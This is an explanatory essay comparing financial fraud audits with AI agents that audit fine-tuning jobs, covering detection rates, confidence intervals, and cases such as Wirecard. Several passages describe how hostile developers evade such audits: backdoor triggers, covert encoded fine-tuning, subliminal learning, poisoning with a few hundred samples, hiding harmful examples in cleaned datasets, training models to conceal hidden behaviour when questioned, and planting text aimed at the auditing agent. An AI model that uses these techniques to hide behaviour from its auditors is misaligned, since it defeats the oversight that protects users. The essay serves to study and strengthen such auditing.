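In some misses, the agent found the harmful behavior but scored it too low. In one audit of the model trained on insecure code, the agent correctly reported that the model wrote code with serious security holes, and found that it gave harmful answers to 11% of the benchmark requests. The agent gave the model a score of 8, which counts as a miss at a cut-off of 9, so the provider would release the model even though the agent had accurately described the danger.

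The 56.2% average weights the eight models equally. Nobody knows how often hostile developers use each attack, but a provider would see a lower detection rate if most used subliminal learning and a higher one if most used backdoors.

### Ten audits and a lead agent

A single agent can fixate on a few examples, and its score for the same job varies from audit to audit. The researchers therefore tried a lead agent, which received the conclusions of ten separate audits and could read their full transcripts. It investigated further before giving its own score. All the agents in this test had only the reading and questioning tools.

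The lead agent caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. At a 5% false positive rate, the gap was much smaller (55.8% versus 40.4%). The lead agent's main advantage may be that it corrects the occasional audit that gives a harmless job a very high score. One such audit in a hundred is enough to sharply lower a single agent's detection rate at 0% false positives.

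Getting this improvement from ten audits and a lead agent would cost more than $10, compared with about $1 for a single audit with these tools and an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. A single agent that also had the adapted benchmark did nearly as well, reaching 45.3% with no false positives.

The lead agent's misses also suggest that bad luck was not the main reason why single agents failed. At a 5% false positive rate, a single agent missed about 60% of harmful jobs. If each miss were independent of the others, ten audits in a row would all miss the same job only 0.6% of the time:

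$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

Yet the lead agent, with ten reports, missed 44%. The comparison is rough because the lead agent weighs the reports instead of flagging a job whenever one of them is alarming, but it suggests that the agents tend to miss the same jobs. Repeating an audit would then add less protection than calculated, just as a second annual audit by the same methods may not catch a fraud that the first one missed.

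### One false alarm in 100 audits

The 1% false positive rate comes from a single benign audit out of 100. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate $p$ runs between the values at which the result would be very surprising. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more false alarms would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$1 - (1-p)^{100} = 0.025$$

The upper limit is the rate at which one or none would have that probability:

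$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99} = 0.025$$

The interval for the agent's false positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so it might wrongly flag between about 3 and 540 of every 10,000 honest jobs.

Even this wide interval assumes that the 100 audits were independent, and they were not. They covered only five models, and 20 audits of one model all meet the same peculiarities. Survey statisticians handle this problem by estimating an effective sample size:

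$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of audits, $m$ is the number per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between two audits of the same model. The researchers did not report $\rho$. If it were 0.2, the 100 audits would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. If it were 1, every audit of a model would give the same verdict, and the 100 audits would carry as much information as five. Finding no false alarms on five benign models would then be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 52%. More audits of the same five models would not solve this, because they would not show how often the agent raises false alarms on other honest customers' jobs.

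The detection rate of 56.2% has the same weakness. Its confidence interval would run from about 48% to 64% if the 160 audits of harmful fine-tuning were independent. But most of the six attack classes included only one model, so the experiment provides little evidence of how detection varies within a class.

Two choices probably also inflate the headline detection rate. The researchers compared nine sets of tools on the same 13 models and reported the best detection rate at 1% false positives. When many options perform similarly, the best result is usually partly due to luck. The researchers also set the cut-off using the same audits they then scored. A stricter test would fix the tools and the cut-off in advance and then try them on new models.

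### Planted cases and real ones

Despite these limits, Egler and colleagues could count every miss because they had made the harmful jobs themselves. No study of corporate fraud can do this. They could also count false alarms, which are hard to count in finance because an auditor's suspicion of an honest company may never become public.

Planted cases also let researchers repeat an audit. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, explained that a human auditor cannot investigate the same test model twice, because the first attempt reveals the answer. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like, changing one tool and keeping everything else the same, which is how they produced the table of nine tool sets. In financial auditing, by contrast, nobody can have 20 firms independently audit the same company's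 accounts.

The earlier agents had an easier task in one respect. Every model in the auditing game that inspired them had something wrong with it, and auditors had to find out what it was. An agent that inspects fine-tuning jobs must first decide whether anything is wrong. Most real jobs will be harmless, whereas 8 of the 13 models in the 2025 test were harmful.

Planted cases may not resemble real ones. The harmful jobs came from published research, so the test leaves out unpublished attacks, just as the fraud record leaves out undiscovered frauds. Both gaps probably make detection look better than it is. The researchers also confirmed that each harmful model was dangerous by testing it on the same 330 requests that the agent's benchmark uses, so every planted case was certain to fail that benchmark once the agent found the right way to prompt it. A real developer might want help with one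 narrow crime that the 330 requests barely cover.

The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers based them on whether a dataset came from an attack but asked the agent how dangerous each model was. Innocent training can weaken a model's safeguards. When the agent wrote a request in a simple code, one of the benign models listed ways to destroy property, although the original model refused. A high score for that benign model is a false alarm if the test measures the developer's intent, but arguably correct if it measures danger.

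The agent's 56.2% rate is not directly comparable to the financial figure of fewer than one in ten. The agent's rate is the chance that one audit flags a job of a known type in a private test, whereas the financial rate covers the whole life of a real fraud and counts only public exposure. Comparing the two therefore can't establish that the agent is the better detector, though it may well be.

### Since the experiment

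The agent's results depended on the model that ran it. With the reading and questioning tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, while Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign jobs suitably low scores but couldn't elicit harmful behavior from the harmful models. Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4 with several generations of newer models, and working out a code from a few examples is a fairly recent ability, so a current model would probably catch more of the covert attacks.

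A newer model would not necessarily be a better auditor overall. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the three models compared at exposing harmful models, but its sensitivity also led to more false positives. A newer model may also refuse parts of the job. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle encoded text or material about weapons, such as biological weapons.

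As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication with a newer model or a larger test set. The researchers released the agent's code, but repeating the experiment exactly is becoming impossible. One of the 13 harmful models used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and the service that trained all 13 stops taking jobs in January 2027. Researchers could still run the same kind of test on other providers' models.

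In the closest successor, *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, training the add-on to make each model state its own behaviour when asked. They then tested it on nine new models, all with covert encoded attacks. The add-on's training had not involved codes or the removal of safeguards.

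For each model, a program condensed the answers into five guesses about what the fine-tuning had taught the model. Shenoy and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the program five times per model. Overall, 57.8% of the runs succeeded, and seven of the nine models had at least one success. The add-on revealed that the models would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the codes.

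That 57.8% is not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because all nine models were harmful, so the result has no false positive rate, and because five guesses give more chances of success than one score. The add-on worked without the training data, whereas Sonnet 4 without that data caught at most 19.4% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The add-on requires access to the weights, as do two other approaches. One uses monitors that read a model's internal activations, for which MATS, a research training programme, lists an accuracy above 99% on encoded attacks. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes the other approach and compares the weights before and after fine-tuning.

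No provider appears to have said publicly that it runs an auditing agent on its customers' jobs. The checks OpenAI and Microsoft have described are automatic tests of the data or the finished model. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but other services are still opening. Thinking Machines Lab, where Schulman worked when the 2025 paper came out, removed the waiting list for its service in December 2025, according to its *Tinker* announcement. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists hosted fine-tuning among the ways to widen access to a capable model in stages before anyone can download it.

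## Reliance on what the audited party says and supplies

A financial auditor gets much of the evidence from the managers who prepared the accounts. Those managers know the business best, but they may also be the people committing the fraud. An auditing agent has the same problem whenever the developer controls the evidence it receives.

### How a manager's word becomes evidence

While planning the audit, auditors ask managers questions such as how the company makes its sales and whether anyone suspects fraud. They ask more questions when a figure looks odd. If sales jumped in December but deliveries did not, for example, the finance director might explain that a large customer bought goods and asked the company to store them until spring. At the end of the audit, the managers sign a representation letter confirming that they have given the auditor all the relevant records and disclosed any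 fraud they know about.

Auditors need such explanations to know where to look. In the December example, they can read the contract, write to the customer and look for the goods in the warehouse. An auditor who records the explanation without checking it has no evidence for it beyond the director's word.

Auditing standards require auditors to obtain the representation letter but do not allow them to substitute it for other evidence. The IAASB's revised fraud standard also requires auditors to investigate when people at the company give inconsistent answers. This helps only when managers have not agreed on a story.

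A little probability shows why a manager's word is worth so little. Let $E$ be a piece of evidence that supports the accounts. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{fraud} \mid E)}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{fraud})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{fraud})}{\Pr(\text{honest})}$$

Evidence supplied by the audited company should change the auditor's estimate of the chance of fraud only if a fraudulent company would find it harder to produce than an honest one. Suppose 10 of 100 companies are fraudulent, and every honest company can supply a certain document. If nine of the fraudulent companies can supply it too, nine of the 99 companies with the document are fraudulent, so receiving it lowers the auditor's estimate only from 10% to 9.1%. If a fraudulent company could produce the document only 5% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

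Almost any manager, honest or not, will sign a representation letter, so a signature barely changes the odds of fraud. The letter is useful mainly because it makes the managers responsible for what they told the auditor. Extra documents don't help much either if the same person can fake them all. The nine fraudulent companies that produced the first document would produce a second just as easily, so the chance of fraud would stay at about 9%.

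### What the SEC alleged about failed audits

In many US enforcement cases, auditors accepted an explanation without checking it. *Top 10 Audit Deficiencies* (Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson, 2001) reviewed 56 cases from 1987 to 1997 in which the SEC sanctioned auditors over fraudulent accounts. In 11 of these, nobody had done an audit or the "auditor" was an impostor. In the other 45, the SEC most often alleged that the auditor had gathered too little evidence.

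The same three researchers and Terry Neal later studied the 87 sanctions from 1998 to 2010. They excluded six bogus audits and analysed the other 81 cases, according to Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud*.

| What the SEC alleged | 1987–1997 (45 cases) | 1998–2010 (81 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | 80% | 73% |
| Lack of due professional care | 71% | 67% |
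| Too little professional skepticism | 60% | 60% |
| Too much reliance on inquiry | 40% | – |
| Too little evidence about management representations | – | 54% |

The last two rows overlap in meaning, but the researchers defined the categories differently in each study, so the figures don't show that the problem grew. In 42 of the 81 later cases, the SEC alleged too little evidence, too little care and too little skepticism together, so these categories may also describe the same failure.

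Some auditors didn't challenge explanations that contradicted evidence they had already gathered. Some examined a draft of a sales contract instead of the final version. Others let the company mail the auditor's confirmation requests to its customers, or accepted faxed replies without checking who had sent them. Customer confirmations are a strong kind of evidence, but these auditors weakened them by letting someone else handle them.

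Sanctioned audits are unrepresentative of audits in general. About 9,500 organisations filed financial statements with the SEC each year, so the 87 sanctions amount to roughly one per 1,400 annual filings. The companies in the sanctioned cases were also small, with median assets and revenues below $40 million. A case entered either study only if a fraud came to light and the SEC blamed the auditor for missing it. Once a fraud is public, the auditor's evidence is bound to look insufficient.

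The two studies also lack a comparison group. The SEC alleged over-reliance on inquiry in 18 of the first 45 cases (40%), but nobody counted how often auditors rely on inquiry just as heavily at honest companies, or in audits that catch a fraud. If they did so in 40% of all audits, the habit would have no connection with missing fraud. The studies are good evidence that accepting managers' explanations is common in failed audits, but they can't show how much it lowers the detection rate.

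### Confident managers and plausible excuses

Experiments can provide the missing comparison, because the researcher decides which auditors hear which explanation. In *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes*, Amble (2015) described an experiment by the accounting professor Jennifer Joe and her colleagues. They gave 67 senior auditors from major firms an invented company to audit. The company was either high-risk or low-risk, and its manager sounded either confident ("I am absolutely certain…") or hesitant ("I suppose…").

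The manager's confidence made no difference at the low-risk company. At the high-risk company, auditors relied more on the confident manager's explanations, planned fewer tests and chose less reliable kinds of test. This is backwards, because the audit risk model calls for more testing when inherent risk is higher, and a liar can easily sound certain.

Joe's explanation is that people who try to ignore something end up thinking about it more. Auditors know that a manager's confidence should not sway them, and they try hardest to discount it when the stakes are high, so they keep thinking about it. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that auditors already trusted the low-risk company's manager so much that sounding confident could not increase their trust.

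*Expressed Confidence and Skepticism*, a dissertation on the same question, found that auditors treated a manager's confidence as a reason to believe the manager when the company's controls were weak, and ignored it when controls were strong. The dissertation had raised the possibility that auditors would treat confidence as a sign of deception when controls were weak. It may not independently confirm *Auditors' response to management confidence and misstatement risk* (Aghazadeh and Joe, 2022), because it appears to come from the research that led to that paper. The dissertation's study had only 67 participants across four versions of the task, or about 17 for each, so the direction of the effect is more believable than any estimate of its size.

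Managers can also explain away a deliberate misstatement after an auditor has found it. *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements* (Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle, 2024) uses two experiments to compare excuses, which make an act seem unintentional, with justifications, which make it seem appropriate. To hide a deliberate misstatement, managers who had left information out of a document preferred excuses such as "I forgot". Excuses were less suited to active misrepresentation. Auditors who were given the excuses became less skeptical, particularly when the misstatement was an omission.

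An omission leaves little evidence of intent, because a line left out on purpose looks the same as a forgotten one. An auditor who finds an omission may therefore correct the figure, classify the misstatement as an error and not investigate the rest of the fraud. To detect fraud, the auditor has to find the false entry and also recognise that the person explaining it may have written it on purpose.

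Managers control both the amount and the content of the evidence auditors get. In research publicised by the University of Florida (2025), uncooperative clients deterred auditors from following up their suspicions. Auditors shielded from direct contact with such clients saw them as riskier and kept investigating. In an experiment in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, however, highly skeptical auditors annoyed the client, who then gave them less evidence.

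### Wirecard's confirmation letters

An auditor who does more than question managers can still depend on them without knowing it. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after conceding that €1.9 billion in its accounts had never existed (bbc.bm, 2026). In earlier years, its auditors had received letters from a Singapore firm saying that the firm held large sums for Wirecard.

R Shanmugaratnam, the director of Citadelle Corporate Services, issued 13 false confirmation letters between March 2016 and April 2018, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The letters stated that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion of Wirecard's money in escrow. They covered three financial years and went to Wirecard, two related companies and their auditors, according to Singapore Law Watch.

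The court found that Shanmugaratnam intended to deceive the letters' recipients and wanted to keep his business relationship with two Wirecard executives, Jan Marsalek and Oliver Bellenhaus, and with a British businessman, James O'Sullivan. It also found that O'Sullivan had instigated five of the letters. In January 2026 it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal.

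These letters were near the top of the ranking of audit evidence because they came from a named outside party that claimed to hold the money. But the ranking assumes that the outside party is independent, and Citadelle's director was working with people inside Wirecard. Thirteen letters from him were not much better than one, since he would sign the rest if he was willing to sign the first, and each was about as informative as a statement from Marsalek.

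The letters came from Citadelle and were issued by the director named on them, but their content was false, so checking their authenticity would not have solved the problem either. An auditor could have learned more by asking for something that only a firm with the money could do, such as transferring part of it to an account the auditor could inspect. Shanmugaratnam could not have moved any of the €1.1 billion he vouched for in the letters.

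The German courts have not finished with the case. In September 2026 the presiding judge in Munich said the court had found no sign that Wirecard's supposed business with third-party partners in Asia existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies guilt and says others stole real profits. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026). Investors have also sued Wirecard's auditor, EY. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled their joint test case inadmissible in October 2026, and their lawyers want to resume the individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The Singapore judgment establishes that someone deceived the auditors, but not whether the auditors should have noticed.

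### The rule that records are genuine

Until its latest revision, the international fraud standard allowed auditors to "accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The rule was practical, because a large audit involves thousands of invoices, contracts and bank statements, and few auditors are trained to spot a good forgery. But it also helped dishonest managers, because a forger tries to give the auditor no reason for doubt.

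The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) confirms that the board removed this sentence from ISA 240. Accounting firms and professional bodies generally objected because they feared that courts or regulators would read the deletion as a new duty to check authenticity. Audit regulators wanted the board to also remove the same idea from ISA 200, the standard that sets out an auditor's overall objectives. The board left it there for the time being and passed the question to its project on audit evidence.

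The deletion changes less than it appears to. Auditors must still investigate a document if something makes them believe it may not be authentic. The revised standard gives examples of warning signs, including out-of-sequence serial numbers, unfamiliar fonts, and files edited after their supposed completion, but it also states that auditors need not carry out procedures designed to look for them. The board also declined to require a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic investigations.

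The revised ISA 240 may therefore no longer give auditors permission to trust documents, but they can still trust most of them in practice. Most audits of 2026 accounts will still come under the old wording. In August 2026 the IAASB published draft revisions to three other standards, including the one on audit evidence, and is taking comments until 15 December.

### Which evidence a developer controls

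A hostile developer can make false representations, just as a dishonest manager can. The developer might state that a job will produce a customer-service assistant, or label a set of examples "safety training". The fine-tuned model's answers about itself are also a kind of representation, because the developer can train it to produce output that conceals hidden behaviour when an auditing agent asks about it.

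Whether the developer produced the evidence is only a rough guide to its reliability. The agent that Egler and colleagues tested caught far more harmful jobs by reading the dataset the developer had written than by questioning the models.

The dataset was useful because it had to teach the model the harmful behaviour for the attack to work, which limited what the developer could put in it. Ordinary questions do not limit the developer in this way. A better test of reliability is therefore whether a hostile developer could make the evidence look innocent and still get the harmful model they wanted. The table applies this test to each kind of evidence.

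| Evidence | Provider-run audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose of the job | Easy to fake | Easy to fake |
| Labels and descriptions in the dataset | Easy to write, though the model also learns from them | Easy to fake |
| Training examples | Possible to disguise, but they must still teach the behaviour | Easy to fake by showing a different dataset |
| The fine-tuned model's account of itself | Possible to shape through training | Possible to shape through training |
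| Its answers to ordinary questions | Often easy to keep harmless | Often easy to keep harmless |
| Its answers to prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour | Hard to fake | Hard to fake, if this is the model that users will get |
| The original model's answers | Out of the developer's reach | Out of reach if the auditor obtains the model independently |

Comparing the fine-tuned model's behaviour with the original model's gives the agent evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer says. It resembles asking Citadelle to move the money, because both test an action instead of relying on a description. Unlike a bank transfer, however, the comparison requires the right prompt, and the agent usually gets the idea for that prompt from the developer's own dataset.

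Labels inside a dataset are harder to classify, because they can change the model as well as describe it. One benign model in the 2025 experiment was trained on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. Egler and colleagues note that the same kind of code causes broad misbehaviour without this framing, but not with it. A financial auditor can ignore a reassuring note on an invoice, because the note doesn't alter the transaction. An agent can't ignore the word "educational" and has to test whether and how it changed the model. It shouldn't just believe the label, because the researchers accepted that someone could use that model to obtain working exploits.

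A dataset may also contain text addressed to the auditing agent. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their agent, but they thought a sophisticated adversary might succeed.

Some of the human problems should matter less in a provider-run audit. The agent never meets the developer, and a similar separation helped the auditors in the Florida research. An annoyed developer cannot withhold evidence that the provider already has. Excuses also matter much less, because the provider will want to block a dangerous model whatever the developer intended. An excuse might still affect whether the provider closes the developer's account.

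It is harder to predict how an agent would respond to a developer's confidence. Joe's explanation of the experiment depends on how human memory works, so it gives no particular reason to expect the same mistake from a language model. But an agent might give weight to a confident statement for other reasons. Egler and colleagues gave their agent the names of the two models and the dataset file, but no statement from the developer about the purpose of the job, so their results don't show what effect such a statement would have.

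### Showing that a dataset produced a model

In a provider-run audit, the developer cannot swap the dataset after training, but an outside auditor has to establish that the dataset it receives is the one that produced the model. Suppose the software firm from the earlier example trained its hospital model on 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and gives the auditor only the other 9,900. Every example the auditor reads is a real training example, but the dataset misrepresents the training because it omits the harmful ones.

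An auditor with access to the probabilities that the models compute can check whether the supplied examples played a part in the training. For an example $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model assigns to the example's answer, given its prompt. The auditor calculates

$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Training on an example normally raises the probability of its answer, so $\Delta(x)$ should be positive for most of the dataset. It should also be higher for the dataset than for similar examples that the auditor wrote and the developer never saw. If it isn't, the developer has probably supplied the wrong dataset.

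This test would not catch the software firm, because all 9,900 examples would pass. Accountants also distinguish between checking that recorded items are real and checking that the records are complete. Completeness is harder to establish, because the auditor has to find items that the records leave out.

To test completeness, the auditor can use reperformance, training the original model on the 9,900 examples the firm supplied. If the firm left nothing out, the result should behave like the firm's model. The two won't match exactly, because training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples. The auditor therefore needs to train several models to measure how much they differ by chance, then check whether the firm's model differs from them by more than that.

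Even a careful comparison can miss a small omission. Both models may answer almost every ordinary question the same way and differ only on the kind of prompt that the 100 missing examples covered. The auditor could compare weights instead of guessing those prompts, but 100 examples out of 10,000 might change the weights by less than the random variation between training runs. The auditor also has to know the training settings, such as how many times the model went through the data, and these are one more representation from the firm. A mismatch between the models could mean that the firm hid some data, or only that it misreported a setting.

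Retraining is also expensive compared with the audit. At the average price in the 2025 experiment, five training runs would cost $600.

A simpler solution is for the auditor to do the training. The firm hands over its dataset, the auditor trains the original model on it, and the hospital uses the resulting model instead of the firm's. Nobody then has to prove where the weights came from. Similarly, financial auditors post their own confirmation requests. The hospital would still need to check that it received the model the auditor examined. It can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the weights that change if anyone alters them.

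### How far detection should fall

If financial auditors miss fraud partly because managers control the evidence, an auditing agent's detection rate should fall as the developer controls a larger share of the evidence. A developer controls a piece of evidence if they could change it and still get the harmful model.

The existing results fit this prediction loosely. The agent did worst on subliminal learning, where the dataset contained no clue, and much better on the backdoor, whose trigger phrase was visible in the data. But the results cover only a few models, and the attacks differ in many other ways.

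A direct test would keep the models and the agent's tools the same and change only the data the agent is given. Researchers could have the agent audit each harmful model with its complete dataset, then with a quarter, half and all of the incriminating examples removed. They would also give it incomplete datasets for some benign models, so that it could not identify the harmful ones just by noticing that data was missing. In each condition, they would set the cut-off for flagging a model to give a 1% false positive rate.

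The 2025 agent's detection rate was 56.2% with the complete dataset and all tools, and at most 19.4% without the dataset. An agent that received a fully cleaned dataset should therefore have a detection rate below about 20%. The rate could be even lower if innocent-looking examples misled the agent, or higher if the agent found model behavior that the supposed training data could not explain. If detection stayed near 56%, the prediction would be wrong, and control of the evidence would matter much less for agents than for accountants.

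Researchers could test the effect of representations separately by adding a confident statement that the job's purpose is harmless to some provider-run audits, a hesitant one to others and none to the rest. Detection should fall only slightly, because the agent would still have the real dataset and both models. A large fall after the confident statement, especially on jobs the agent would otherwise have scored as risky, would mean that it shares the weakness of the 67 senior auditors. Providers could then avoid the problem by withholding the statement until the agent had given its score.

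## Sampling, materiality and concealment

Even when the records are complete and genuine, an auditor can miss a fraud by never looking at the entries that contain it. Auditors test only some of a company's transactions and tolerate misstatements that are not material. These shortcuts work well for honest mistakes, but they also help a manager hide fraud.

### Why auditors test a sample

Audit sampling means checking some of the items in an account to judge the whole account. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* justifies this on the grounds that the time and money saved are usually worth the risk of an occasional wrong conclusion.

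Every item in an account should have a chance of selection, so that the sample represents the whole. The auditor then scales up the errors found in the sample to estimate the total. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the account.

This works when mistakes are common and scattered. If a careless clerk gets one invoice in 20 wrong, a sample of 50 will probably contain two or three of the mistakes. A sample is much less useful when bad items are rare. If a share $p$ of the items is bad and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing every bad item is

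$$\Pr(\text{miss every bad item}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of items are bad, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them. The auditor needs to sample 299 items for a 95% chance of including at least one bad item. The table shows how quickly the chance of catching one falls as bad items become rarer.

| Items checked | 1 in 100 bad | 1 in 1,000 bad | 5 in 100,000 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% missed | 98% missed | 99.9% missed |
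| 299 | 5% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 2,995 | under 0.1% | 5% | 86% |

### How a fraud gets past the sample

A manager can inflate sales by $2 million with five false invoices of $400,000 each. If the company issued 100,000 invoices that year, a random sample of 299 would miss all five 98.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the auditor would have to check about 45,000 invoices.

Auditors therefore don't leave large items to chance. They set a tolerable misstatement for each account, the largest error it could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. The PCAOB expects them to consider individually checking any item that could contain a misstatement of that size. They can also group items by value and choose how many to check in each group. Five invoices of $400,000 would stand out at a company whose invoices are usually for $2,000. The manager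 could instead create 1,000 false invoices of $2,000, but these would make up about 1% of the file, and a sample of 299 would probably include at least one.

Drawing a false invoice is no help if it looks genuine. If a customer is part of the scheme, the invoice will match the contract, the delivery note and the customer's written confirmation. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and warns that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Let $r$ be the chance that an auditor who examines a bad item recognises it. If each item gives an independent chance of recognition, then

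$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = (1-rp)^n$$

When 1% of items are bad and an auditor checks 299, the chance of missing the fraud is 5% if the auditor recognises every bad item they see, but 74% if they recognise only one in ten. If they can't recognise any, a larger sample doesn't help.

Auditors can also cover every transaction at once by comparing totals, such as a bank's interest income with what its loans should have earned. A false entry can go unnoticed in such a total. In *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (Glover, Prawitt and Wilks, 2004), experienced auditors ran a weak test of this kind on a materially misstated account. Those whose test showed no significant difference rated its evidence as stronger than did those whose equally weak test showed one. The first group lowered their ratings only after a more detailed calculation exposed the misstatement. Of 68 other auditors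 asked which result they would rather see, 56 preferred no difference.

### What is too small to matter

If a $20,000 misstatement would not change an investor's decision, it is immaterial, and an auditor has little reason to spend a week searching for it. Auditors set the tolerable misstatement for a single account below the materiality threshold for the whole company, because several small misstatements can add up to a material one.

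Honest mistakes partly cancel out, since some raise profit and others lower it. Deliberate ones usually push in the same direction. Suppose a company has 20 misstatements of $10,000 each and a materiality threshold of $100,000. If each is equally likely to raise or lower profit, their combined effect is typically about $45,000:

$$\sqrt{20} \times \$10{,}000 \approx \$45{,}000$$

If a manager chose all 20 to raise profit, the effect is $200,000, twice the threshold, although each misstatement is as small as before.

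A small misstatement can also matter if it hides a missed forecast. Analysts might forecast a profit of 82 cents a share for a company with ten million shares that actually earned 81.5 cents. The manager needs only another $50,000 to meet the forecast. That is half the $100,000 threshold, yet investors may react strongly to a missed forecast. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of a misstatement as well as its size, and to think more broadly about the audit if they discover fraud. But this guidance helps only after an auditor has found the misstatement and recognised it as deliberate.

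### Drawing auditors to the wrong accounts

A dishonest manager can also influence where auditors look. Barry Minkow, who founded the carpet-cleaning company ZZZZ Best, kept auditors focused on its genuine cleaning business and away from a fake insurance-restoration unit, according to the finance magazine CFO.

In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) tested this tactic on 76 auditors with an average of four years' experience. About two-thirds worked for the four largest accounting firms. Each reviewed the accounts of a fictional packaging company, looking for changes from earlier years that might indicate a misstatement. The company had understated staff pay by about $450,000, which let it beat analysts' profit forecast. Luippold divided the misstatement among the related accounts so that each was wrong by about $225,000, more than twice the $100,000 materiality threshold.

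Luippold split auditors into four groups, according to whether they read a statement from the managers and whether their accounts contained two easy-to-find errors. The statement said that the person responsible for long-term assets had left and that the replacement had little accounting experience. The errors were in those same assets and cancelled out, so profit was unchanged.

| What the auditors received | Auditors | Found the pay misstatement | Found it, among auditors with fewer than five false suspicions |
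|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 19 | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless errors only | 19 | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| A warning about clean accounts | 21 | 23.8% | 6.7% |
| A warning about accounts with harmless errors | 17 | 47.1% | 43.8% |

Auditors did worst when the managers directed them to clean accounts and best when the managers directed them to accounts with harmless errors. Luippold suggests that finding errors in an area already marked as risky made auditors examine everything else more closely. Finding nothing there may have reassured them about the rest. *Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015), the published version of the research, reports the same ordering.

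The size of the effect is much less certain. With all 76 auditors included, the gap between 23.8% and 47.1% could plausibly be chance (p = 0.10). It became statistically significant (p = 0.02) when Luippold excluded the 11 auditors who had listed five or more suspicions about accounts with nothing wrong. Luippold excluded them because an auditor who lists many accounts may include the right one by luck. But six of the 11 came from the group directed to clean accounts, and four of those six had found the misstatement. The experiment also doesn't establish that directing auditors to clean accounts is worse than giving them no direction, because the difference between those groups was not significant in either analysis.

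The overall detection rate may matter more for auditing agents. Only 32.9% of the auditors found the misstatement, although all of them could open every page of the accounts, so sampling cannot explain why the others missed it. Lack of effort does not explain the failures among auditors directed to clean accounts either, since they spent an average of 62 minutes on the task, compared with 35 minutes for those with no diversion.

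### Reading every training example

An auditing agent can largely avoid the sampling problem because a training dataset is finite and a model can read quickly. Egler and colleagues paid about $1 for 24 turns. At that rate, opening 299 examples one at a time would cost about $12, a tenth of the average price of the fine-tuning. The cost would probably be higher because the agent's record of the audit grows with each example. A cheaper model can instead read the whole dataset and report anything suspicious to the agent, as the agent's summary tool does.

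A model that reads every example in a dataset eliminates sampling risk for that dataset, but it still has to select what to report. Egler and colleagues told the cheaper model to concentrate on genuine safety concerns rather than minor issues. This instruction is a materiality threshold expressed in words instead of dollars. It keeps the summary short, but it could also filter out a dataset in which every example is only slightly odd.

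Harmless oddities might also affect an agent differently from Luippold's auditors, who seemed to benefit from finding errors that didn't matter. In the 2025 experiment, finding real but unintended weaknesses in benign models raised the models' risk scores and caused false alarms. Luippold could not measure false alarms because every version of the packaging company contained the deliberate misstatement.

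### Why a few examples can matter

Financial auditors can set a materiality threshold because each misstatement changes the total by its own amount. A false sale of $50 adds $50 to total sales, however many other sales there are. A training example has no such fixed effect, and a small set of examples can teach a model a behaviour that the rest of the data does not remove.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted harmful documents in their training data. One hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

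Fine-tuning existing models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger produced a similar pattern. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the dataset. Increasing the innocent data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

Adding harmless data to a dataset makes harmful examples harder for an auditor to find by sampling, without making them much less effective. Suppose 100 harmful examples are enough to change a model. In a dataset of 1,000, they make up 10%, and a random sample of 20 would miss all of them 12% of the time. In a dataset of 100,000, they make up 0.1%, and a sample of the same size would miss all of them 98% of the time.

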